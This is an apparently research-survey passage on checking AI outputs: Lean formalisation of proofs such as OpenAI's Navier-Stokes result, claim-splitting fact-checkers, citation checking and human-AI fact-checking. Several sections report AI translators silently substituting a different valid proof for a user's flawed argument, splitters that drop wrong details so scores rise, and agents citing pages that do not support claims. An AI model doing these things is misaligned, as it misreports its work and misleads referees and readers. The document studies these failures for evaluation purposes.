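Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim a person wrote, the artefact the computer runs, and the verdict the computer returns. Here the artefact is the Lean file. Lean's verdict on that file is reliable, but Lean can't check whether the file matches the claim, because it never receives the claim.

A small example from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which

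x + y = n

has no solution in natural numbers, counting 0 as one. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity looks too obvious to check, but r doesn't exist. Every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no n meets the definition.

An AI system could translate "the smallest" with a standard Lean function that returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity because both sides equal 4. Lean correctly checked a statement about the number 1, but the textbook's statement was about a number that doesn't exist.

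Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it keeps the claim's objects, assumptions and conclusion, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A Lean proof can meet the first standard and fail the second. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since p(0) is 1 but the product at x = 0 is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof that used the correct roots. Lean's acceptance established the theorem, but the argument that the user had written was still false.

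The usual procedure encourages AI systems to replace the written proof with a different one. A system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the written proof is wrong, the system can only succeed with a different proof. The substitution doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a referee, or to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the written proof's intermediate results.

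### The two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that smooth motion under these equations can break down in finite time, which resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof both in writing and in Lean. The notes to the Lean files, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, state the exact theorem: for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth starting state and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A second version covers fluids whose motion is periodic in space.

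The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written proof is harder to assess. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed it was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found places where they differ. They argue that Lean's acceptance doesn't show the written proof is right, because Lean checked a different argument. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. They work through two examples.

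The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator N that takes a function's derivative in a fixed direction. The function F is defined on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The lemma bounds the function N⁻¹F, which results from undoing N. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two bounds, for some constants C and K, are

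written: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

Both proofs split F into waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about |k|ᵐ. A bound on r derivatives of F limits each wave's size to about (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ. With r = m + 4, the total is therefore at most a constant times the sum of (1 + |k|)⁻³ over all k, and with r = m + 5 the exponent becomes −4.

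Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the written bound also looks sound, given the paper's earlier estimate of how much undoing N enlarges a wave. But the Lean bound is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative, and it doesn't imply the written one.

The second example comes from a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Both versions bound the same integral over a region of size R. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, and let A measure how steeply the difference changes. The written bound contains the term

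(B + 1)√B / R,

where the Lean bound has

(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²).

An inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but converting the Lean bound into the written one would require a bound on A in terms of B. The proofs also use different arguments. The written proof cites a published result about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof takes a route that avoids this result but introduces an extra derivative, which is how A enters the bound.

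Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company said its models may have produced two distinct proofs, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. The two sides therefore agree about the theorem, but someone still has to read the written argument to find out whether it holds throughout. Two differences in 166 pages also don't show how much of the rest matches. Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches but note that checking each one by hand takes a long time.

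### Why no translator can always be faithful

Bastounis and colleagues also extend the textbook example to prove a limit on every program that translates mathematics. Suppose the book now lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉. Suppose it then uses one of them to define n as the smallest natural number for which no natural numbers x₁, …, x₉ make that polynomial zero. To translate the definition faithfully, a program must determine whether such an n exists.

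For a single n, a program can try every combination of x₁, …, x₉. The search stops if it finds a solution and otherwise runs forever. Deciding whether n qualifies therefore means predicting whether the search will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Even a device that could solve it would settle only one n at a time, and if none qualifies, there are infinitely many to rule out.

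The theorem states that the set of polynomials for which n exists is Σ⁰₂-complete, which means that deciding membership is as hard as any question of the form "is there an n such that, for every x, a checkable condition holds?" No program can answer all such questions, even if it is given a solution to the Halting problem. Definitions with more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" produce even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

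So no program can take every mathematical text and always return either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. This is a worst-case limit. It doesn't apply to a program that may answer "undecided", or to one that adds the existence of n to the Lean statement as an explicit assumption. Mathematicians usually prove that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can then translate that proof as well. The theorem gives no estimate of how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers.

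Experience with textbooks is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who inspected the results. One user looked at a book for which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, and couldn't find a single translated statement without a fatal error. These comments come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit, but they suggest that AI checkers can miss mistranslations on a large scale.

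### Translating one sentence at a time

A translator has less room to substitute another argument if it must produce a formal statement for each written step. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way with Isabelle, a proof language similar to Lean. A model translates one sentence at a time, and Isabelle checks each translation. Later sentences can use any that pass. If a sentence fails, the model retries only that sentence, or the user can put it on hold and continue. The user can therefore see which sentence failed, whereas a system that translates the whole proof at once may show only that something failed.

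Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on correct solutions to school-level word problems, using a small Llama model. With one attempt, StepProof verified 6.1% of the solutions, compared with 5.3% when the model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten attempts per step, it verified 27.9%, and the other 72% were false alarms because all the solutions were correct.

Current models would do far better, but one cause of failure lies mostly in how proofs are written. Written proofs contain sentences such as "Make sure you see why this is the case", which give a computer nothing to prove, and some give the reason for a step only after the step. When Hu and colleagues removed or reordered such sentences in 100 solutions to number theory problems, the share that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%. This editing also moves the formal proof further from the original argument, since Isabelle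 then checks a text that the author didn't write.

### LeanSide: formal checks for people who don't know Lean

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks university students' proofs step by step. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of one. A model splits it into small steps and guesses what ambiguous words refer to. The system then writes a Lean statement for each step, with "sorry" where the proof should be, and only afterwards tries to prove it. Separating these two tasks makes it harder for the system to change a student's claim into something easier to prove. A model then translates the Lean statement and any error message back into ordinary language. This model doesn't receive the student's text, so it can't repeat the student's words. The student can compare the translated statement with what they wrote.

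In the user study, 23 students from a linear algebra course worked with LeanSide in two-hour sessions and submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of the proofs fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 correct as far as they went but incomplete. LeanSide very rarely passed an incorrect or incomplete proof. But it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, a false alarm rate of 27%.

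A failed check means only that LeanSide found no proof of the step, which may still be true. LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully, or about 4%. In some cases, its fast prover lacked a fact that the step needed. In others, the student hadn't stated the dimensions of a matrix, which a human reader would have inferred. The proofs averaged about eight steps, so even a low rate per step affected many of them. Guo and colleagues expect stronger provers to reduce these errors.

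Translation was least reliable where students had made mistakes. The experts found unfaithful translations of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. Typically, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose dimensions didn't fit. Lean can't accept such a product even as a statement to be proved, so the translator added the missing transpose, and LeanSide approved a step that the student hadn't written.

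These corrections sometimes helped, because students spotted their mistake when they compared the translation with their own text. When the researchers asked about each step, students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations. Without prompting they might do worse, since they paid most attention to steps with error messages and less to those with a green mark. The final version of the interface requires students to confirm every translation before they submit a proof, but most left this until the end. By then, an early mistranslation could already have caused false alarms in later steps.

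The error messages were often unhelpful even when LeanSide was right to reject a step. Experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps correctly conveyed what was wrong, but only 3 of 13 messages about why a proof was incomplete did. Lean reports the small technical point where an attempted proof got stuck, which can be far from the student's misunderstanding. Reading the Lean code rarely made up for this, and 20 of the 23 students said it gave them no further information they needed.

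Students made progress in 52 of the 87 revisions that followed LeanSide's feedback. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone or with an ordinary critic.

### Tasks that remain for a critic

Once Lean has checked a proof, a critic no longer needs to look for logical errors in the formal version. It can still compare the formal version with the written proof, starting with the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem includes an outside force, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. A critic could point this out to a reader who expected the stronger result.

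Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for such comparisons. The auditor, a person or a model, first records the claim in the author's words and lists every reading of any ambiguous phrase. The auditor then translates the formal version literally into ordinary language. In the textbook example, the Lean definition becomes "the smallest such number, or 0 if there is none", and the part about 0 isn't in the book.

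The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. For example, the theorem in the previous section is that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. This is false for 2 and 3, so Lean should reject the proof if the auditor deletes "greater than 3". If the proof still passes, the formal statement must differ from the written one. Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their toolkit on only two claims, too few to estimate how many mismatches such an audit would miss.

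Some evidence suggests that current models can make these comparisons. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, about both of their Navier–Stokes examples. It described each mismatch in just over three minutes and pointed to the relevant pages and lines of code. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. But the researchers named the passage in their prompts and told the model that they suspected a mistranslation. A proper test would mix unlabelled faithful and unfaithful translations and count both missed errors and false alarms.

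A critic can also explain a failed check, but it first has to work out whether the written step is false, the translation changed it, or the prover failed to find a proof. A student should rewrite the step in the first case, clarify it in the second, and perhaps leave it alone in the third. In one LeanSide session, a student spent extra time searching lecture notes to understand an error message. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same problem and answer, it explained the mistake in broader terms. Guo and colleagues suggest having a model write the explanation and a formal check test it before the student sees it.

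## Splitting long answers into claims and checking them by search

A verifier has to check the claims in a biography or research report by searching for relevant documents, because no program can check them the way Lean's kernel checks a formal proof. A single page can contain fifty claims, some true and some false, so most verifiers first split the answer into short statements (claim decomposition) and then check each one separately.

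### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose an AI answer contains this invented paragraph:

> The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. Its engineer, Thomas Reed, later built the harbour wall at Calder. It is the prettiest lighthouse on the coast. The lamp went electric in 1931, and the last keeper left in 1974.

A typical verifier works through it like this:

1. It splits the paragraph into six statements, such as "the lamp went electric in 1931".
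2. It restores missing context. "The lamp" could be any lamp, so it becomes "the lamp of the Harrow Point lighthouse".
3. It drops opinions. No search can settle which lighthouse is prettiest, so five claims remain.
4. It searches the web for each claim and collects the results, usually as short snippets.
5. A model compares each claim with the snippets and gives a verdict. If the pages date the electric lamp to 1937, the claim about 1931 is unsupported. A claim that no page mentions gets the same verdict, so "unsupported" doesn't always mean false.
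6. It adds up the verdicts. Here the evidence supports four of the five claims, or 80%.

FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It measures the share of an answer's facts that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added a step to restore context and replaced the fixed source with Google searches. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could settle.

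An answer can get a perfect FActScore by making one safe claim and stopping. SAFE's score therefore also rewards quantity. Let S be the number of supported claims, U the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

precision P = S / (S + U)

recall R = S / K, capped at 1

score = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

With 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported claims and K = 64, precision is 40/50 = 0.80 and recall is 40/64 = 0.625. The score is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70.

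This formula can favour a longer, less reliable answer. An answer with 64 supported and 36 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.64, but its recall of 1 raises its score to 0.78. The score also depends heavily on K. With K = 40, the answer that scored 0.70 would score 0.89. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers under comparison, so adding a few wordy models can lower the other models' scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, which avoids the need to choose K.

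### How accurate SAFE is

*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. This suggests that SAFE was more accurate than the annotators, but later tests were much less favourable.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFE with GPT-4o-mini on three benchmarks and found a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported items SAFE passed and the share of unsupported items it rejected. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 on a benchmark with human labels and found that SAFE passed 65.6% of the unsupported claims.

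Raw agreement can hide this weakness when most claims are supported. In the largest of the *ElementCheck* benchmarks, for example, about four in five sentences are supported. A missed error here means passing an unsupported claim, and a false alarm means flagging a supported one.

SAFE also needs many model and search calls. A single claim can take 13: two to restore context and check relevance, five to write search queries, five to run the searches, and one to give the verdict.

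### Splits that change the meaning

A splitter can make a false answer look accurate by dropping an incorrect detail from a claim. If it shortens "the lamp went electric in 1931" to "the lamp went electric", the wrong date disappears, the remaining claim is true, and the paragraph scores five out of five. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) warns about this kind of alteration.

Restoring context can add too much to a claim. If the splitter expands "the lamp" to "the lamp of the lighthouse that Thomas Reed built", a mistake about Reed would cause a correct claim about the lamp to be marked wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that SAFE's method added an unnecessary fact to about 1.7% of claims, compared with 9.6% for a simpler method.

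It's also unclear when to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which could be split into claims as trivial as "California exists". Trivial claims raise the score. If the splitter added that Harrow Point has a lighthouse, that the lighthouse had a lamp and a keeper, that Reed was an engineer and that Calder has a harbour wall, the paragraph's score would go from 4/5 to 9/10 or higher without the paragraph becoming more accurate.

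Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small Llama model to split sentences in a way that suits a particular verifier. The verifier estimates the probability that the evidence supports each part. Let p be the geometric mean of those probabilities, and let ℓ be 1 if the whole sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. The splitter earns

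1 − (p − ℓ)².

For an unsupported sentence, ℓ = 0. If the verifier gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.6, the reward is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the splitter isolates the false part and the verifier gives the two parts 0.9 and 0.1, then p = √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and the reward rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The splitter receives separate rewards for correct formatting and for good splits. Another model grades the splits against a checklist.

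When Magomere and colleagues left out the checklist and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's accuracy, the splitter learned to leave sentences mostly whole. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items, rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in the splitter's training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on answers to general knowledge questions.

With all the rewards, the splitter averaged 71.8% over six tests, using 8.1 parts per input. The same Llama model averaged 69.8% using VeriScore's instructions, which produced 8.3 parts, and 65.5% using FActScore's, which produced 22.9. Human raters found that FActScore's splits covered the text well but almost always overlapped. Splitting too little also caused errors. An earlier method, which averaged 1.7 parts, caught only 8% of the unsupported answers in a set of long Microsoft Copilot responses.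 The new splitter caught half of them, but its balanced accuracy on that set was only 55.5%, so better splitting did not solve the problem for long answers.

### Partial credit for a wrong detail

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses the difficulty of splitting claims that depend on conditions, such as "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this sentence fully produces the claim that France has 64.5 million people, which may be false without the date and the exclusion. If the sentence is kept whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false.

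TriQua stores a core fact (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two attached qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier reads all three together but marks each separately. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, and the critique can name the year as the error. The partial credit is debatable, since a population figure attached to the wrong year is false, but the separate marks show a reader where the error is.

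Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human scores for 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote. Across five models, TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 and differed from them by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. VeriScore's correlated at 0.88 to 0.89 and differed by about 0.09, so the improvement is small. An overall score can also be close to the human score despite wrong verdicts on individual claims, if missed errors and false alarms cancel out.

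Judging a claim whole sometimes works better than splitting it. On short claims supplied with their evidence, a model that judged each claim whole reached an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, which splits claims into parts. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua rejects a claim if any part fails, so each additional part adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. This test required no searching, however, and narrower claims might help a verifier find the right page.

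### Misleading combinations and omissions

Suppose an answer says that Thomas Reed built both the lighthouse and the harbour wall, but two different engineers with that name built them. A search for each claim finds a page about a Thomas Reed that supports it, so both claims pass, even though the answer wrongly treats the two men as one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that FActScore has this weakness, and presents a version that groups the facts in a paragraph and checks them all against the same person.

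That repair doesn't help when the facts are about the right person but the connection between them is wrong. For example, an answer could report two true events in an order that implies a false cause. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of texts, made from summaries of books and television episodes, in which each claim is correct but the overall story is false.

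A claim-by-claim check also can't detect what an answer leaves out. If the Harrow Point lighthouse fell into the sea in 1998, a visitor would want to know, but the paragraph contains no claim about it to check. SAFE's recall doesn't help, because it counts supported claims regardless of their importance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents on the question, extracts a list of reference facts from them, and measures how many the answer covers. It would catch this omission only if a retrieved document mentioned the collapse.

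### When the search results don't settle the question

A search snippet may match the words of a claim but omit the fact needed to judge whether it is true. *EAVer* gives the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years, and a verifier can easily misread them.

Wang and colleagues found that a more targeted second search worked where simply giving the verifier more text did not. Their system, ElementCheck, keeps sentences whole and maps which people, places, dates and other things each one connects. If the map has separate pieces or a long chain of connections, the system checks each connection separately. It then rewrites any unsettled connection as a fuller claim and searches again.

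The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini when the system could use the second search on any sentence, even a simple one. The sentence labels are based on human judgments of individual claims.

| Evidence | Missed errors, one search | False alarms, one search | Missed errors, second search | False alarms, second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | 84% | 5% | 48% | 11% |
| 20 snippets | 89% | 3% | 57% | 9% |
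| Passages from 5 full pages | 91% | 7% | 59% | 10% |

The extra text apparently distracted the model. When ElementCheck limited its closer checks to complicated sentences, the share of sentences that needed a second search fell from 58.6% to 21.4%. With this limit, it missed 44% of errors and wrongly flagged 13% of supported sentences.

ElementCheck's main advantage over VeriScore is that it needs fewer searches. It made 21 per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. On sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, their balanced accuracy was about the same (73.8% and 74.4%), although ElementCheck was better at separating contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence.

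Sources can also conflict. ElementCheck records a conflict internally but reports "not enough information", so a reader can't tell a disputed date from one that nobody has written about. Counting sources doesn't resolve a conflict either. If five tourist websites copied 1871 from the same leaflet, they provide only one piece of evidence, and a single archive record that gives 1873 may be stronger evidence than all five. The same page can also turn up in searches for different claims. Zheng and colleagues found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that older methods collected for an answer were repeats, so one bad page could affect several verdicts.

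### Searching only when unsure

Several newer methods save money by combining or skipping searches. VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, collects evidence for whole sentences and uses one trained model to extract and judge the claims. FIRE searches only when the model's confidence in a claim is below a threshold.

EAVer (September 2026) lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same subject, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found, and judges the whole group. It can reuse the note for later claims. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to do this on 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 produced with access to the correct labels.

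The next table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a human-labeled benchmark that EAVer was not trained on. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and one other. SAFE, FActScore, FIRE and VeriScore ran on GPT-4.1, while this version of EAVer is a trained Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
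| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 0 | 54.3% | 89.7% |

EAVer had the best macro-F1 while running about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, but it still passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. On the other benchmark it passed 41.6% of them, compared with 38.3% for VeriFastScore. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored only claims worded similarly to one of the annotators' claims, so methods that split text differently were graded on different claims.

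The risk in EAVer's approach is that the checker will be confident in a false claim and never look it up. A model is likely to have high confidence in a widespread misconception because the claim is familiar. The model that wrote the answer may have learned the same misconception from similar text, in which case the checker agrees with it and labels the claim "supported" without consulting any document.

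The published results only partly measure this risk. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of its high-confidence claims, 67.3% of its medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of its low-confidence claims. About one in seven high-confidence verdicts was therefore wrong. That group includes claims that EAVer looked up because a related claim was doubtful, and Zheng and colleagues don't give a separate figure for claims judged from memory. They also don't report how many of the group's unsupported claims EAVer caught, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

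Skipping searches for high-confidence claims doesn't seem to have raised EAVer's overall miss rate on FaStFact-Bench. Without the confidence rule, it made 7.7 searches per answer instead of 4.1, but its miss rate stayed at about 36%. The rule may still have changed which errors it missed, since extra searches can correct some wrong verdicts but cause others by turning up misleading pages. An operator could check this by looking up a random sample of the high-confidence claims.

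Other measures of confidence have the same weakness. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that ask a model the same question repeatedly and check whether each claim recurs. This can expose guesses, but it would miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

### Checking citations in AI research reports

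Research agents that write long reports usually cite web pages, so the verifier knows where to look, but a citation can fail in several ways. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that said the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page existed but gave the date as 3 November. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. It doesn't treat a page that fails to load as contradicting the claim.

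Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Giving three models a link-checking tool reduced the share of confirmed dead links to below 1%, but the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment.

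A citation may link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations from 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 48% of its cited claims.

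As the limit on tool calls for research rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them.

These support rates may be too low, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. It is harder to explain the decline with more searching by this rule, unless the models also changed where they placed their citations. A language model made the judgments, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them.

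Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors to the agents that introduced them. Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the inputs that agent received. It distinguishes unsupported statements from three citation faults: relying on uncited material, giving no citation, and giving too few. On 50 sentences, its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time (kappa 0.62).

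In Nvidia's research system AI-Q, the agent that gathers notes made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, which assembles the final report. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Much of what the other agents write never reaches the report, so an agent's error rate is a poor predictor of how many errors it adds to the final report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it source snippets instead of the other agents' notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points.

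When agents in AI-Q summarized one document at a time, 3.8% of their extracts had problems, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries that combined several search results. This fits the suggestion by Onweller and colleagues that accuracy suffers when sources are combined.

Even a perfect citation check would miss claims without a citation, and it would pass a claim that repeats an outdated or disputed source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a verifier that searches beyond the sources a report cites. The verifier reads the whole report for context, summarizes the documents it finds, and then uses follow-up questions to look for details the summaries left out. Its accuracy on claims from research reports was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's.

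The labels for that test were hard to establish. Specialists with PhD-level training judged claims in their own fields, including hidden claims with known answers, and got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of these hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists probably went wrong mostly by missing errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed objections and evidence from AI verifiers. Huang and colleagues used the same process to correct the benchmark's labels. This probably improved the labels, but they may favour verifiers that reason like the ones that helped correct them.

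## What kind of help makes human fact-checkers more accurate

The specialists who judged claims for *DeepFact* became far more accurate after reading objections and evidence from AI verifiers, but the result doesn't show which of the two helped. A verifier's output can include the pages it found, quotations from them, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Any of these could help a person when the verdict is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

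Fact-checkers over-rely on an assistant when they accept its wrong verdict and do worse than they would have done alone. To measure this, researchers need to compare aided and unaided fact-checkers on the cases the assistant got wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tendency to trust automated output too much seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

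### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied two ways of combining people with an AI checker: dividing the cases between them, and showing people the checker's work. The study used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

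The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged each claim in a sentence after searching the web. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The checker's confidence was the share of usable outputs that matched the majority verdict. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable outputs, the final verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

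The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and single human raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. The team sent those 280 sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of

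(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

People can therefore improve on a checker that is better than they are overall, provided that they are better on the cases they receive, which have to be identified from the checker's confidence. Like other measures based on repeated answers, this confidence would miss a misconception that appears in all 50 runs. The team also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the final result, so the reported gain may be slightly too high, although other thresholds below 0.74 also improved on the AI alone.

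### Ten ways of showing the checker's work

The team next asked whether the checker could help people with the sentences it found hard, even though people were already better at judging them. It divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. All of them could search the web for themselves. One group had no other help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output:

- **Search results:** one group saw the checker's queries, with links and short snippets.
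- **Evidence:** one group also saw a numbered list of word-for-word quotations that the checker had selected.
- **Reasoning, verdicts and confidence:** six groups saw various combinations of these. The reasoning came with the evidence and cited it by number.
- **Debate:** one group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences. The paper doesn't state the 45% in the last row, but it follows from the published figures.

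| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved fact-checkers' overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Reasoning with a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but caused clear over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused clear over-reliance. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

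Search results alone had almost no effect (68.7%), which suggests that selecting quotations mattered. However, in direct comparisons, evidence did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of help, so its lead over the rest is uncertain.

A quotation can help a rater even when the checker misreads it. Suppose the checker finds a page that dates the Harrow Point lighthouse's electric lamp to 1937, but still judges a claim that dates it to 1931 accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation may notice the conflict, but may miss it if the checker's confident argument for "accurate" is shown too.

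The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right about the cases people receive. Let a be that share. If the effects in the table stayed the same for other sentences, the percentage of correct ratings would be

with evidence: 79.3a + 64(1 − a)

with evidence, reasoning and verdicts: 86a + 45(1 − a).

Showing a rater evidence gives better results than showing the verdict until a reaches about 0.74. Above about 0.76, the AI alone is more accurate than a single rater with either kind of help. Showing the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between these values. The paper's results are consistent with this. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some of the more leading displays did better than evidence, but the checker alone did better than both.

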